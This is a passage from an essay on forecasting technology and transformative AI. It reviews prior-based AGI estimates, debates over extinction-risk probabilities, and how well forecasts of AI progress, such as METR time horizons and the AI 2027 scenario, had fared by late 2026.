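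Researchers have since tried language models on a similar task. *Bridging AI and Science* (2024) links scientific problems to the AI methods that people have used on them. It used 1,225 papers from 2023 and 2024 to test whether various prediction methods, including a language model given the existing links in its prompt, could predict new links. A model trained on those later papers may appear to predict a link when it is reproducing one from its training data. To rule this out, the researchers also tested an older model whose training data stopped in September 2021.

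A predicted link means only that two concepts will appear in the same paper, which might report a breakthrough, a failure or a passing comparison. The forecasts also cover a short period, three years in Krenn's challenge. And the method can only link concepts that already have names. In 2018 Google introduced BERT, a language model that soon appeared in thousands of papers. A forecaster working in 2017 could have predicted that researchers would combine some of the ideas behind BERT, but not any link to BERT itself. This is MacIntyre's point about the wheel, and researchers could measure this limit by counting how many of the important links of 2020 involved a concept that nobody had named in 2017.

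### Trees that people draw by hand

Some organisations draw maps much more like the one Ćirković wants, with people deciding what goes in. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that Drexler co-founded, has made tech trees for nanotechnology, neurotechnology, space, longevity and cryptography. Foresight Institute's *Tech Tree* presents them as a guide for newcomers and funders, showing the state of each field, its bottlenecks and who is working on what. In a recorded talk, the institute's research director, Aaron King, describes the aim as something like a graphical Wikipedia. The institute has since added a tree for secure AI that sets out open problems and possible solutions.

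The *Fundamental Development Gap Map v1.0*, published by Convergent Research, which promotes mid-sized scientific projects, lists gaps that hold a field back, the tools or data that could fill each one, and the groups already working on them. Starting from gaps resembles the way Drexler worked backwards from his molecular factory. Working scientists have already noticed most of the gaps.

Fortier-Dubois does not mean his historical tree to predict future technology, according to beSpacific's *Historical tech tree*, but his experience of making it is relevant to anyone who wants to map the future. He decided that a technology probably deserved a place if it had its own Wikipedia page. He admits in Asterisk that months after starting, when he was sure he had everything really important, he was still finding gaps, including the compass and semiconductors. He missed these even though he was listing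 technologies that already exist and that thousands of people have written about.

The tree also contains links that nobody would have drawn in advance, which fits Kauffman's argument about screwdrivers and engine blocks. Scotch tape, invented in 1930, led in 2004 to the isolation of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The revolver probably led to the film camera, by way of an astronomer who borrowed its rotating mechanism to photograph Venus crossing the sun.

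Nobody seems to have checked any of these hand-drawn trees against what happened later. The Foresight Institute's trees are the best suited to such a check because they include claims about bottlenecks. In ten years, someone could take each goal that people had reached and record which of the listed prerequisites they had needed, which they had bypassed, and which essential steps were missing from the tree. The missing steps would be the most interesting result, since they would show how often the mapmakers had failed to foresee the interactions that the critic worries about.

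The historical tree could provide a quicker test. A researcher could hide everything after 1900 and ask people, or a program, which of the remaining technologies inventors would combine next. Lucky guesses would be rare, because the tree's 1,550 technologies form about 1.2 million pairs and the tree links only about 1,700 of those pairs. The program would have to be built without information about the 20th century, and people would be hard to test fairly because they already know much of what was invented then.

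### Technologies with no past

All of these maps start from existing categories. Farmer and Lafond's method needs a few years of cost data, the patent studies need patents, and Krenn's network needs named concepts. Most of the tested forecasts cover no more than 20 years, and those about research concepts cover only a few. The complexity critique is too pessimistic about forecasts within these limits.

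The error formula cannot bound the error for a technology that nobody has built. Such a technology has no past changes, so m is zero, and the term τ²/m grows without limit as m approaches zero. A mapper could borrow a rate from other technologies, but their rates differ too much for this to help on its own. At the rates Farmer and Lafond measured, milk would become about a third cheaper over 20 years and transistors about 22,000 times cheaper. Sievert's method might narrow that range for a design that an exploratory engineer has already worked out, but it cannot do so for a technology that no one has thought of.

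Cost trends are more useful once a dangerous technology has appeared. Suppose a machine that could make a weapon costs 10 million dollars, and small groups could afford it at 10,000. If its cost falls as fast as that of solar modules, governments have about 69 years before small groups can afford it. If it falls as fast as the cost of transistors, they have about 14. A few years of prices would begin to show which was more likely, so they would be worth collecting from the start. This only works for weapons that are expensive at first, unlike Bostrom's imaginary bomb, which almost anyone could have afforded on the day the recipe got out.

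## What the dispute implies for forecasting transformative AI

Forecasters of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future) can extend trends from decades of data on computing power, spending and test results. But people often treat when this AI will arrive and what will happen afterward as one question.

The complexity critique is fairly weak against forecasts that transformative AI will arrive, because arrival is a single target that several routes may reach, and a forecaster can give odds on it without listing the inventions along the way. Popper's argument still counts against predicting a precise date, because the last step may be a discovery that nobody has made. The critique is much stronger against forecasts of the consequences, which depend on how AI combines with other technologies, what uses people find for it and how governments react.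 Someone could therefore give a probability for transformative AI by 2060 and reasonably decline to predict its consequences.

### How wild is the claim?

Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), asked how good a forecast of transformative AI must be before people should take it seriously. He meant AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He put the chance of its arriving at more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Many people reply that a claim this wild needs overwhelming evidence. Karnofsky had felt the same at first, so he tried to work out what could justify that reaction.

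Karnofsky concluded that the burden of proof usually depends on a prior, the probability someone gives a claim before examining the detailed evidence. Hardly any start-up becomes the next Google, so a founder who expects theirs to do so has to explain what makes it different. Karnofsky looked for priors that would count against his own forecast in the same way.

The harshest prior applies to Karnofsky's claim that this may be the most important century. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, there are 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total, and only one can be the most important. Karnofsky replied that this century is plainly unusual. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and if civilisation lasts for billions of years, people alive now are among the very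 first. He thought these facts raised the prior to about 1 in 1,000.

His own figures imply a probability of about 1 in 6. He gave a two-thirds chance of transformative AI this century, then at least a 50 per cent chance that humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in world events, and then at least a 50 per cent chance that whatever replaced them could build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. To get from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 6, he would need evidence that is about 200 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. That is a heavy burden of proof, but it falls mainly on the two claims about consequences. Someone could reject both and still accept his dates for the arrival of transformative AI.

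Another prior comes from economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and Karnofsky thought transformative AI might raise this to 100 per cent or more, which would double the economy in a year or less. At 3 per cent, doubling takes 23 years. If such a change were close, one might expect growth to be speeding up already, and Karnofsky accepted the lack of a speed-up as a reason to doubt very early dates, such as 2036. Over the whole of history, though, growth has mostly accelerated, and one model that extends the acceleration produces explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Its author warned against reading this literally, because the model cannot fully account for a change as sudden as the Industrial Revolution. World growth has also slowed since the 1960s.

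Sceptics also say that enthusiasts have repeatedly promised human-level AI. Karnofsky cited a review that found only one real peak of such promises, from 1956 to 1973. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. One wave of overconfidence is a reason for caution, but not a long series of false alarms. Karnofsky disclosed that this review, like the reports he used on growth and on the history of AI research, came from Open Philanthropy, which he helped lead.

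He dealt with other priors more briefly. Many people have thought their own cause was the most important in the world, and most were wrong. No expert consensus supported or contradicted his forecast, because no field studied the question. He complained that a rule such as "ignore claims like this" would mislead people who do live in the most important century. That is true, but the same rule would be right in every other century. His complaint is a good reason to check the claim carefully, because so much depends on it, but it does not make the claim more likely.

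### Forecasting from failure alone

Karnofsky took one of his priors from *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021). Davidson estimated the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) while ignoring nearly everything about how AI works. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and each year heard only how much effort researchers were making and that they had not yet built AGI.

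The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for a similar problem, estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow from the number of days it has risen so far. Under this rule, the chance of success next year after n years of failure is 1/(n + 2). After 64 years of failure, from 1957 to 2020, the chance of success is 1/66 in the next year and 20 per cent within 16 years. But the rule also gives a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year of research and 91 per cent within the first ten, and ambitious research seldom succeeds that quickly.

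Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, p. In the simplest version, the chance of success in the next year after n failures is

1 / (n + 1/p)

With p = 1/300 and n = 64, this is 1/364. Each further failure adds one to the denominator, so the chance of failing in all of the next 16 years is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 = 0.958

That leaves a 4 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2036. The formula would have given 5 per cent for the first 16 years of research. The 64 years of failure make little difference because the formula starts from the assumption that AGI is likely to take centuries.

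The result depends mostly on p, which Davidson chose by comparing AGI with other ambitious goals. One of his lists has 11 goals that scientists and engineers reached in a median of 75 years, which would suggest a p of about 1/76. He preferred a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, presumably in part because a list of successes leaves out the goals people are still pursuing. He described all these comparisons as fairly weak evidence.

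His central estimate was 8 per cent rather than 4, because calendar years are not the only way to count attempts. An attempt could instead be a 1 per cent increase in the total work researchers have done, or in the computing power behind the largest AI system. A doubling then contains about 70 attempts, and Davidson expected both quantities to grow quickly. Counting researchers' work gave 8 per cent by 2036, and counting computing power gave 15. He gave each of the three methods a weight of 30 per cent and kept 10 per cent for the possibility that AGI is impossible. The weighted average is

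0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.3 × 15 = 8.1 per cent

His full calculation also allowed for a later start to serious research and adjusted the weights for the failures so far. Other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1 to 18 per cent.

This forecast doesn't depend on a map of future technologies, so the complexity critique largely doesn't apply to it. Davidson also tried a version in which researchers had to reach several goals before they could build AGI. That lowered the probability of AGI in the early decades but gave similar results for 2036, because the forecaster doesn't know how many goals are left. A critic who says that AGI requires many separate advances would need to show that many are still missing.

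These figures are now out of date. If nobody builds AGI by the end of 2026, the version that counts calendar years will give a 2.6 per cent chance for the following ten years, down from 4 per cent for the 16 years from 2021. The estimate will have fallen even though AI improved enormously over that period, because the method does not account for how close researchers are to the goal. Davidson listed this among its weaknesses. His method is a sensible starting point, but it is a poor basis for a forecast on its own once there is better evidence.

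### Could the answer be never?

Some critics would put the probability that AGI is impossible far above 10 per cent. In 2022 Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman extended Kauffman's argument about screwdrivers to AI. They argued that general intelligence requires noticing new uses for things, and that no algorithm can deal with these uses because nobody can list them in advance. Only living organisms, in their view, can do so. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reached a similar conclusion in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, published the same year. They argued that human intelligence belongs to a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically well enough to run it on a computer.

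Neither conclusion follows. A person can notice that a screwdriver would make an aerial without consulting a complete list of uses. A program wouldn't need such a list either, but it would need some way to judge whether a use would work when one comes up. Landgrebe and Smith may be right that nobody can copy a brain in software, but engineers might reach general intelligence by another route, as they built aeroplanes without copying birds.

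The claim about new uses can be partly tested. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on about 14,000 household problems that called for unusual uses of ordinary objects, such as opening a sealed box with a key because its tip is hard and sharp. The models had to choose an object and the part of it to use. On average, they chose the right object 51 per cent of the time, but both the right object and part only 19 per cent of the time. They did better when the use was common.

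These scores are low, but much higher than guessing would produce. The objects had about seven parts each, so picking one part at random from five objects would be right about 3 per cent of the time. The answer key may also have lowered the scores, since a sensible solution that it left out would count as wrong. The language model GPT-5.2 helped to write the problems and the key, but scored only 18 per cent itself. Newer models have replaced those in the study, so the study is poor evidence of what AI can do now.

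Kauffman could fairly object that an answer key contains only uses that a person or program has already listed, so a benchmark based on one cannot show whether AI can find uses that nobody has thought of. The 3-SAT algorithms that AI found in October 2026 are better evidence, since experts had believed that no such algorithm existed. But mathematics has fixed rules, and Kauffman's argument is about a world where the relevant possibilities keep changing. A more direct test would be to ask AI for new uses of existing equipment and have engineers try them.

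### Ten steps by 2043

Complexity can also make AGI look unlikely without making it impossible. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, entered a competition in which Open Philanthropy asked for arguments about the future of AI. They took the target to be AI that does nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less and is already in use on a large scale. They listed ten things that would have to happen and estimated the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

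| Condition | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
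| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The lowest estimate is for cost. Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, judged computers to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and expected hardware to improve at most a hundredfold in 15 years. To match a brain on cost, AGI would then have to run on about a thousandth of the computation they attributed to a brain. They thought this possible, since their range for AGI ran from 10,000 times less computation than a brain to 10,000 times more.

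Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying any ten probabilities together will nearly always give a small number. For the total to reach 10 per cent, the typical step would need a 79 per cent chance instead of 58. The usual objection, which Gwern makes about technological goals in general, is that such lists leave out alternative routes. If each of the five technical steps had a second, independent route just as likely to work, the total would rise from 0.4 to 3.6 per cent. They replied that they had described the steps broadly enough to cover every route.

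That is a reasonable answer, but some of the steps are necessary only for the target they chose. AI that automated research could transform the world while costing far more than $25 an hour, and perhaps without many robots or a huge increase in chip production. Without those three steps, the probabilities of the other seven multiply to 9 per cent, though this figure is rough because each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. For comparison, if Karnofsky's probability rises steadily between 2036 and 2060, it passes 20 per cent by 2043. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from the target, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders required widespread use and so included some of the consequences of transformative AI in a forecast of its arrival.

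### Knowing nothing about the consequences

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks nobody can forecast AI's consequences. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) observed that nobody at the beginning of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring. Printing helped produce the scientific revolution, but it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. In response to warnings that AI may cause human extinction, he recommends "radical agnosticism" and regards every specific scenario as unlikely. He adds that it is easier to describe how the world could be destroyed than how it could keep working, so people who keep thinking about the future tend to talk themselves into pessimism.

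The blogger Scott Alexander accused Cowen of reasoning that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), he imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but that would be no reason to relax. Alexander considered three ways to defend Cowen's conclusion:

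- *Inventions have hardly ever threatened humanity.* No major invention has killed everyone, so perhaps AI won't either. But a sceptic could instead count the times a more intelligent human species replaced an earlier one, which would suggest that AI is extremely dangerous. The history does not show which comparison to use.
- *Extinction is only one of many possibilities.* Someone could list 100 things the aliens might do, of which killing everyone is only one. That would not make the chance 1 per cent, since the possibilities aren't equally likely, and a more inventive person could always add to the list.
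- *Nobody has proved the danger.* Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, some doctors took a lack of studies on human transmission as a reason not to worry. A lack of proof does not make a probability zero.

Alexander was right that uncertainty doesn't make anything safe. But his summary left out Cowen's argument that the long calm most Americans have known will end whether or not they develop AI. Cowen thought AI could bring great benefits, help with other dangers and keep the United States ahead of China. That is a case for going ahead despite the uncertainty, but it relies on forecasts of the kind Cowen says nobody can make, including one that the good will considerably outweigh the bad.

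Alexander also overreached when he wrote that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 per cent probability. AI might lead to extinction, permanent dictatorship or lasting prosperity, and a person who knows nothing about AI can't give all three a 50 per cent chance. The probability they should give each outcome depends on how they divide up the possibilities, as Alexander's own objection to listing scenarios shows. His estimate of a 33 per cent chance of extinction therefore has to rest on specific arguments about AI, as would a lower estimate.

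### Should governments use these numbers?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that such estimates should not guide policy. They ask how a forecaster could justify a probability of human extinction from AI to a sceptic. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid by combining physics with the frequency of smaller impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median forecasting expert at 0.38 per cent.

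A good track record does not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1 per cent. The second will greatly exaggerate rare dangers. Yet it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the first would get the better Brier score. That figure applies if the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, about 80,000 would probably be enough, but that is still far more than anyone could ask about events decades away.

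Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting when AI will reach a particular milestone, but they warn that the milestone has to be meaningful. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96 per cent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this by exam performance. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the estimate but thought governments could learn very little from it.

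They also say that the burden of evidence falls on whoever wants to restrict AI development, who must justify the estimate of risk behind the proposal. Their reason is that governments should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. That is fair, but they also claim that such restrictions would probably *increase* the risk of extinction, and this claim needs evidence too. One reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. Hickman (2024), who works at Metaculus, also disagreed with them in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, arguing that probabilities for rare and unprecedented events can be useful for policy.

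### Slow adoption and fast attacks

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will transform the economy over decades, however fast the underlying methods improve, because companies have to turn the methods into products, and people and institutions then have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until they redesigned their factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

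Narayanan and Kapoor decline to look beyond this period. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they write, people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. In 2025 they exchanged views with the team behind AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. According to their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the AI 2027 team kept asking what the world would look like in 2035 or 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor refused to say, because they think it depends on choices that people have yet to make. The two groups later set out what they agree on in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

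The refusal is consistent with the complexity critique, but the forecast of slow change depends on treating AI like electricity. Alexander would ask why electricity is the right comparison. Factory owners needed 40 years to redesign their factories around electricity, but that may be a poor guide if AI can do the redesigning itself.

The comparison is weakest for deliberate harm. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted that AI was affecting jobs slowly but worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed in their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case for calm about misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers and on how well societies prepare.

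They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Limiting nuclear weapons was at least somewhat practical because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but they see no such physical bottleneck for AI and say openly available models are only months behind the best. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, by contrast, think transformative AGI will almost certainly need chips from very expensive factories. Both views may be right if advanced chips limit who can build the most capable AI first but do little to stop others from copying it later.

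Narayanan and Kapoor would put the controls on later steps toward an attack. To make a biological weapon, someone needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials whether or not the attacker uses AI. To choose these controls, they have to know what an attack requires, and a tech tree records that kind of dependency. So a partial map can be useful even to people who doubt long-range forecasts of AI.

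### A technology that changes the other dates

Most technologies on a tech tree lead to a few others, but AI that could do research would speed up work on nearly every technology in the tree. Hanson guessed that molecular manufacturing was one to three centuries away at the current pace. If AI made every step ten times faster, that would become one to three decades. The past rate of improvement would also no longer be a good guide for forecasts that extend cost trends.

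The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra expects an AI civilisation to develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light within a year or two of this kind of take-off. Epoch AI points out that this claim depends both on how capable AI might become, which people have thought hard about, and on how difficult the technologies would be to build, which has received much less thought. It proposes that researchers pick one technology, state their assumptions about the number, speed and abilities of the AI workers, and estimate how long those workers would need. The only public example it knows of is by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that the system could double in size within weeks.

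To the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligent AI would do, Epoch AI answers that researchers can start with something easier to imagine, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If those could build a molecular factory within a few years, more intelligent ones could too, so this gives a lower bound on what a superintelligent AI could do, as exploratory engineering does for future technology. If a billion expert-level AIs could not build one, more capable AIs still might, but the disagreement would then be about a specific ability.

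These estimates would also show that AI can change the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose that a vaccine needs two years of research and eight years of trials, while the weapon it protects against needs 19 years of research and one year of construction. Without AI, the vaccine arrives after 10 years and the weapon after 20. If AI makes research ten times faster but doesn't speed up trials or construction, the vaccine takes 8.2 years and the weapon 2.9. The weapon comes first whenever AI speeds up research by more than about 2.4 times.

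A tech tree would look the same in both cases, since AI has not changed what either technology requires. To foresee the reversal in their order, a mapper would have to record how much of the work on each technology is thinking and how much is waiting for physical processes. A government that wanted the vaccine first would then know to shorten the trials rather than speed up research, because faster research would help the weapon more.

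## How forecasts of AI have fared up to late 2026

Forecasts about AI have reached their target dates unusually quickly. Many forecasters gave dates and probabilities, so anyone can work out how far off they were and in which direction. Most of them looked only one to four years ahead, so their record is a better test of short-range forecasting than of forecasting decades ahead.

### One chance in 43

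In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held the tournament that produced the estimates of extinction risk Narayanan and Kapoor criticise. The 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters, meaning people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what AI went on to achieve:

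| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3 per cent chance, for a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. The experts gave it 8.6 per cent and scored 0.84. A forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. The superforecasters' median date for the gold medal was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, about ten and five years too late. The same improvements in language models raised all four results in the table, so they should not be counted as four separate mistakes.

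The experts' greater optimism about technology, rather than a better understanding of AI, may explain why they forecast AI more accurately than the superforecasters. The same optimism made their climate forecasts less accurate. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Over all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

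### A year ahead

People did much better over a single year. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI. Most had some experience in the field, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year:

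| | Starting value | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
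| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for two of the five test scores were almost exactly right. The forecasts of AI's effects were worse. Revenue was nearly twice as high as expected, and public concern was less than a third as high. Part of the revenue error came from a starting figure that was several months old. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold even from the corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion.

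Other forecasters overestimated revenue. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, roughly projected that AI revenue would reach $100 billion a year by 2026. According to a two-year scorecard of his essay *Situational Awareness*, the most generous estimate in March 2026 was $60 billion. The scorecard lists his forecast of AGI by 2027 as still open.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has a weaker record than the survey had on test scores. It has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions, made between 2018 and 2025, and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Most were predictions of particular events, which are harder to forecast by extending a curve.

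### The length of a task

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has produced the most closely watched trend in AI. Its researchers time skilled people on more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software, and then give the tasks to an AI agent. They fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long the agent can run.

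In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated that horizons were doubling every seven months, and extended that trend to predict that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month. At that rate, the horizon should have reached a little over three hours by April 2026. According to Globaia, an organisation that charts global change, it was roughly 17 hours, more than five times the projected length. Even if the doubling time went back to seven months, the horizon would reach a working month, or about 167 hours, in 2028, two years before the deadline.

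The 17-hour figure is uncertain. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6, a slightly earlier model, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, which leaves little room to measure a better model.

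The choice of tasks also affects the estimated trend. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows that this left the doubling time for the whole period since 2019 at about 196 days, but cut the estimate for the years since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth from about 4.6-fold a year to 6.9-fold.

Most of the error, however, came from a real change of speed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the organisation's capabilities index, which combines many tests, began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Extending the earlier trend from that month would have predicted only about half of the progress of the next two years. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Popper's argument concerns this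 kind of event, since a new method changed the slope and the earlier data contained no sign of it.

After the break, the trend was linear again, and Epoch AI estimates a steady rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score in November 2025 was 154, so extending the trend gives about 163 by summer 2026. The actual score was about 161, less than two months behind the trend.

### The scenario called AI 2027

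AI 2027, published in April 2025, narrated the next few years month by month, including test scores, company finances, spying and politics, which is much riskier than extending a curve. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that he and his co-writers accepted a lower chance of being right in exchange for more detail. The overall timing was close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing.

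The writers have graded themselves twice. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, so that 13 months of the story took 20 months in reality. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project raised this to between 70 and 90 per cent. Some of the individual predictions were:

| Subject | Prediction | Outcome |
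|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18bn | About $20bn |
| Leading company worth $500bn | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over other US companies | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| China's lag behind the best US models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
| China merges its AI projects, mid-2026 | Happens | No sign of it |
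| Leading company secure against criminal gangs and insiders, mid-2026 | Achieved | Not achieved |

The predictions about money and China's lag were good. The writers say their worst error was overestimating how much attention the public would pay to AI, as respondents to the AI Digest survey also did. The writers wonder whether they chose a bad measure, since AI seems to them much more prominent than a year earlier, even though the results of the poll they used have not changed.

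A single figure for pace depends heavily on such choices. The writers' original graph of time horizons contained a mistake. Progress was at 104 per cent of the predicted pace when measured against the curve they had meant to draw, but at 66 per cent against the one they published. Measuring pace also makes sense only where events are following the story at some speed. It works for revenue, but if China never merges its AI projects, the story was wrong on that point, not just early.

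The scenario's hardest test comes at the end of 2026. A timelines model published with it implies that by then AI will succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a person about three working weeks, or 120 hours. In spring 2026 the longest task length measured at that success rate was 3.1 hours. To reach 120 hours by the end of December, it would have to double about every seven weeks.

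### Mathematics out of order

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The solution proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, followed in November and was also found with AI.

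Few experts had expected anything like this so soon. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who collectively gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem of this kind by about 2050. That date was about 24 years too late. The researchers also got the order wrong, expecting a machine to be able to wire a new house about a decade before one could solve such a problem.

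Mathematicians and AI companies were too cautious as well. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said that its hardest problems would probably "resist AIs for several years at least". *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* recounts that about a month later OpenAI's o3 model solved 25 per cent of the problems, up from about 2 per cent for earlier models. Tao was talking about the hardest problems, which o3 may not have solved, so this alone did not prove him wrong. In *AI progress and recommendations*, from November 2025, OpenAI expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. Its own agents made more significant discoveries over a year earlier than it expected.

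Forecasters had better clues by June 2026. Mathematicians had given AI ten research-level problems, and *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model solved six or seven. That result made it reasonable to expect AI to settle some open problems within a year, but gave much less reason to expect a solution to Navier–Stokes within three months.

Some people may well have predicted all this, as Leinster predicted networked home computers, but readers would have had the same trouble knowing whom to believe. The AI Digest survey is a better example of foresight, because its respondents' median forecast for FrontierMath was within one percentage point of the actual score. But FrontierMath consists of problems with known answers, so its score could rise exactly as forecast without showing which open problem AI would solve, or when.

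A plausible reason mathematics went first is that a computer can check a formal proof line by line, so an AI system can try enormous numbers of ideas and find out at once which ones work. A robot learning electrical work gets slower and more expensive feedback, since somebody has to build a wall for it to practise on. Someone mapping future technologies in 2023 who sorted kinds of work by how easily a machine could check them might have put mathematics ahead of wiring. That ordering would have been useful on a coarse map, although it would not have included a date.

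### Uneven research, steady totals

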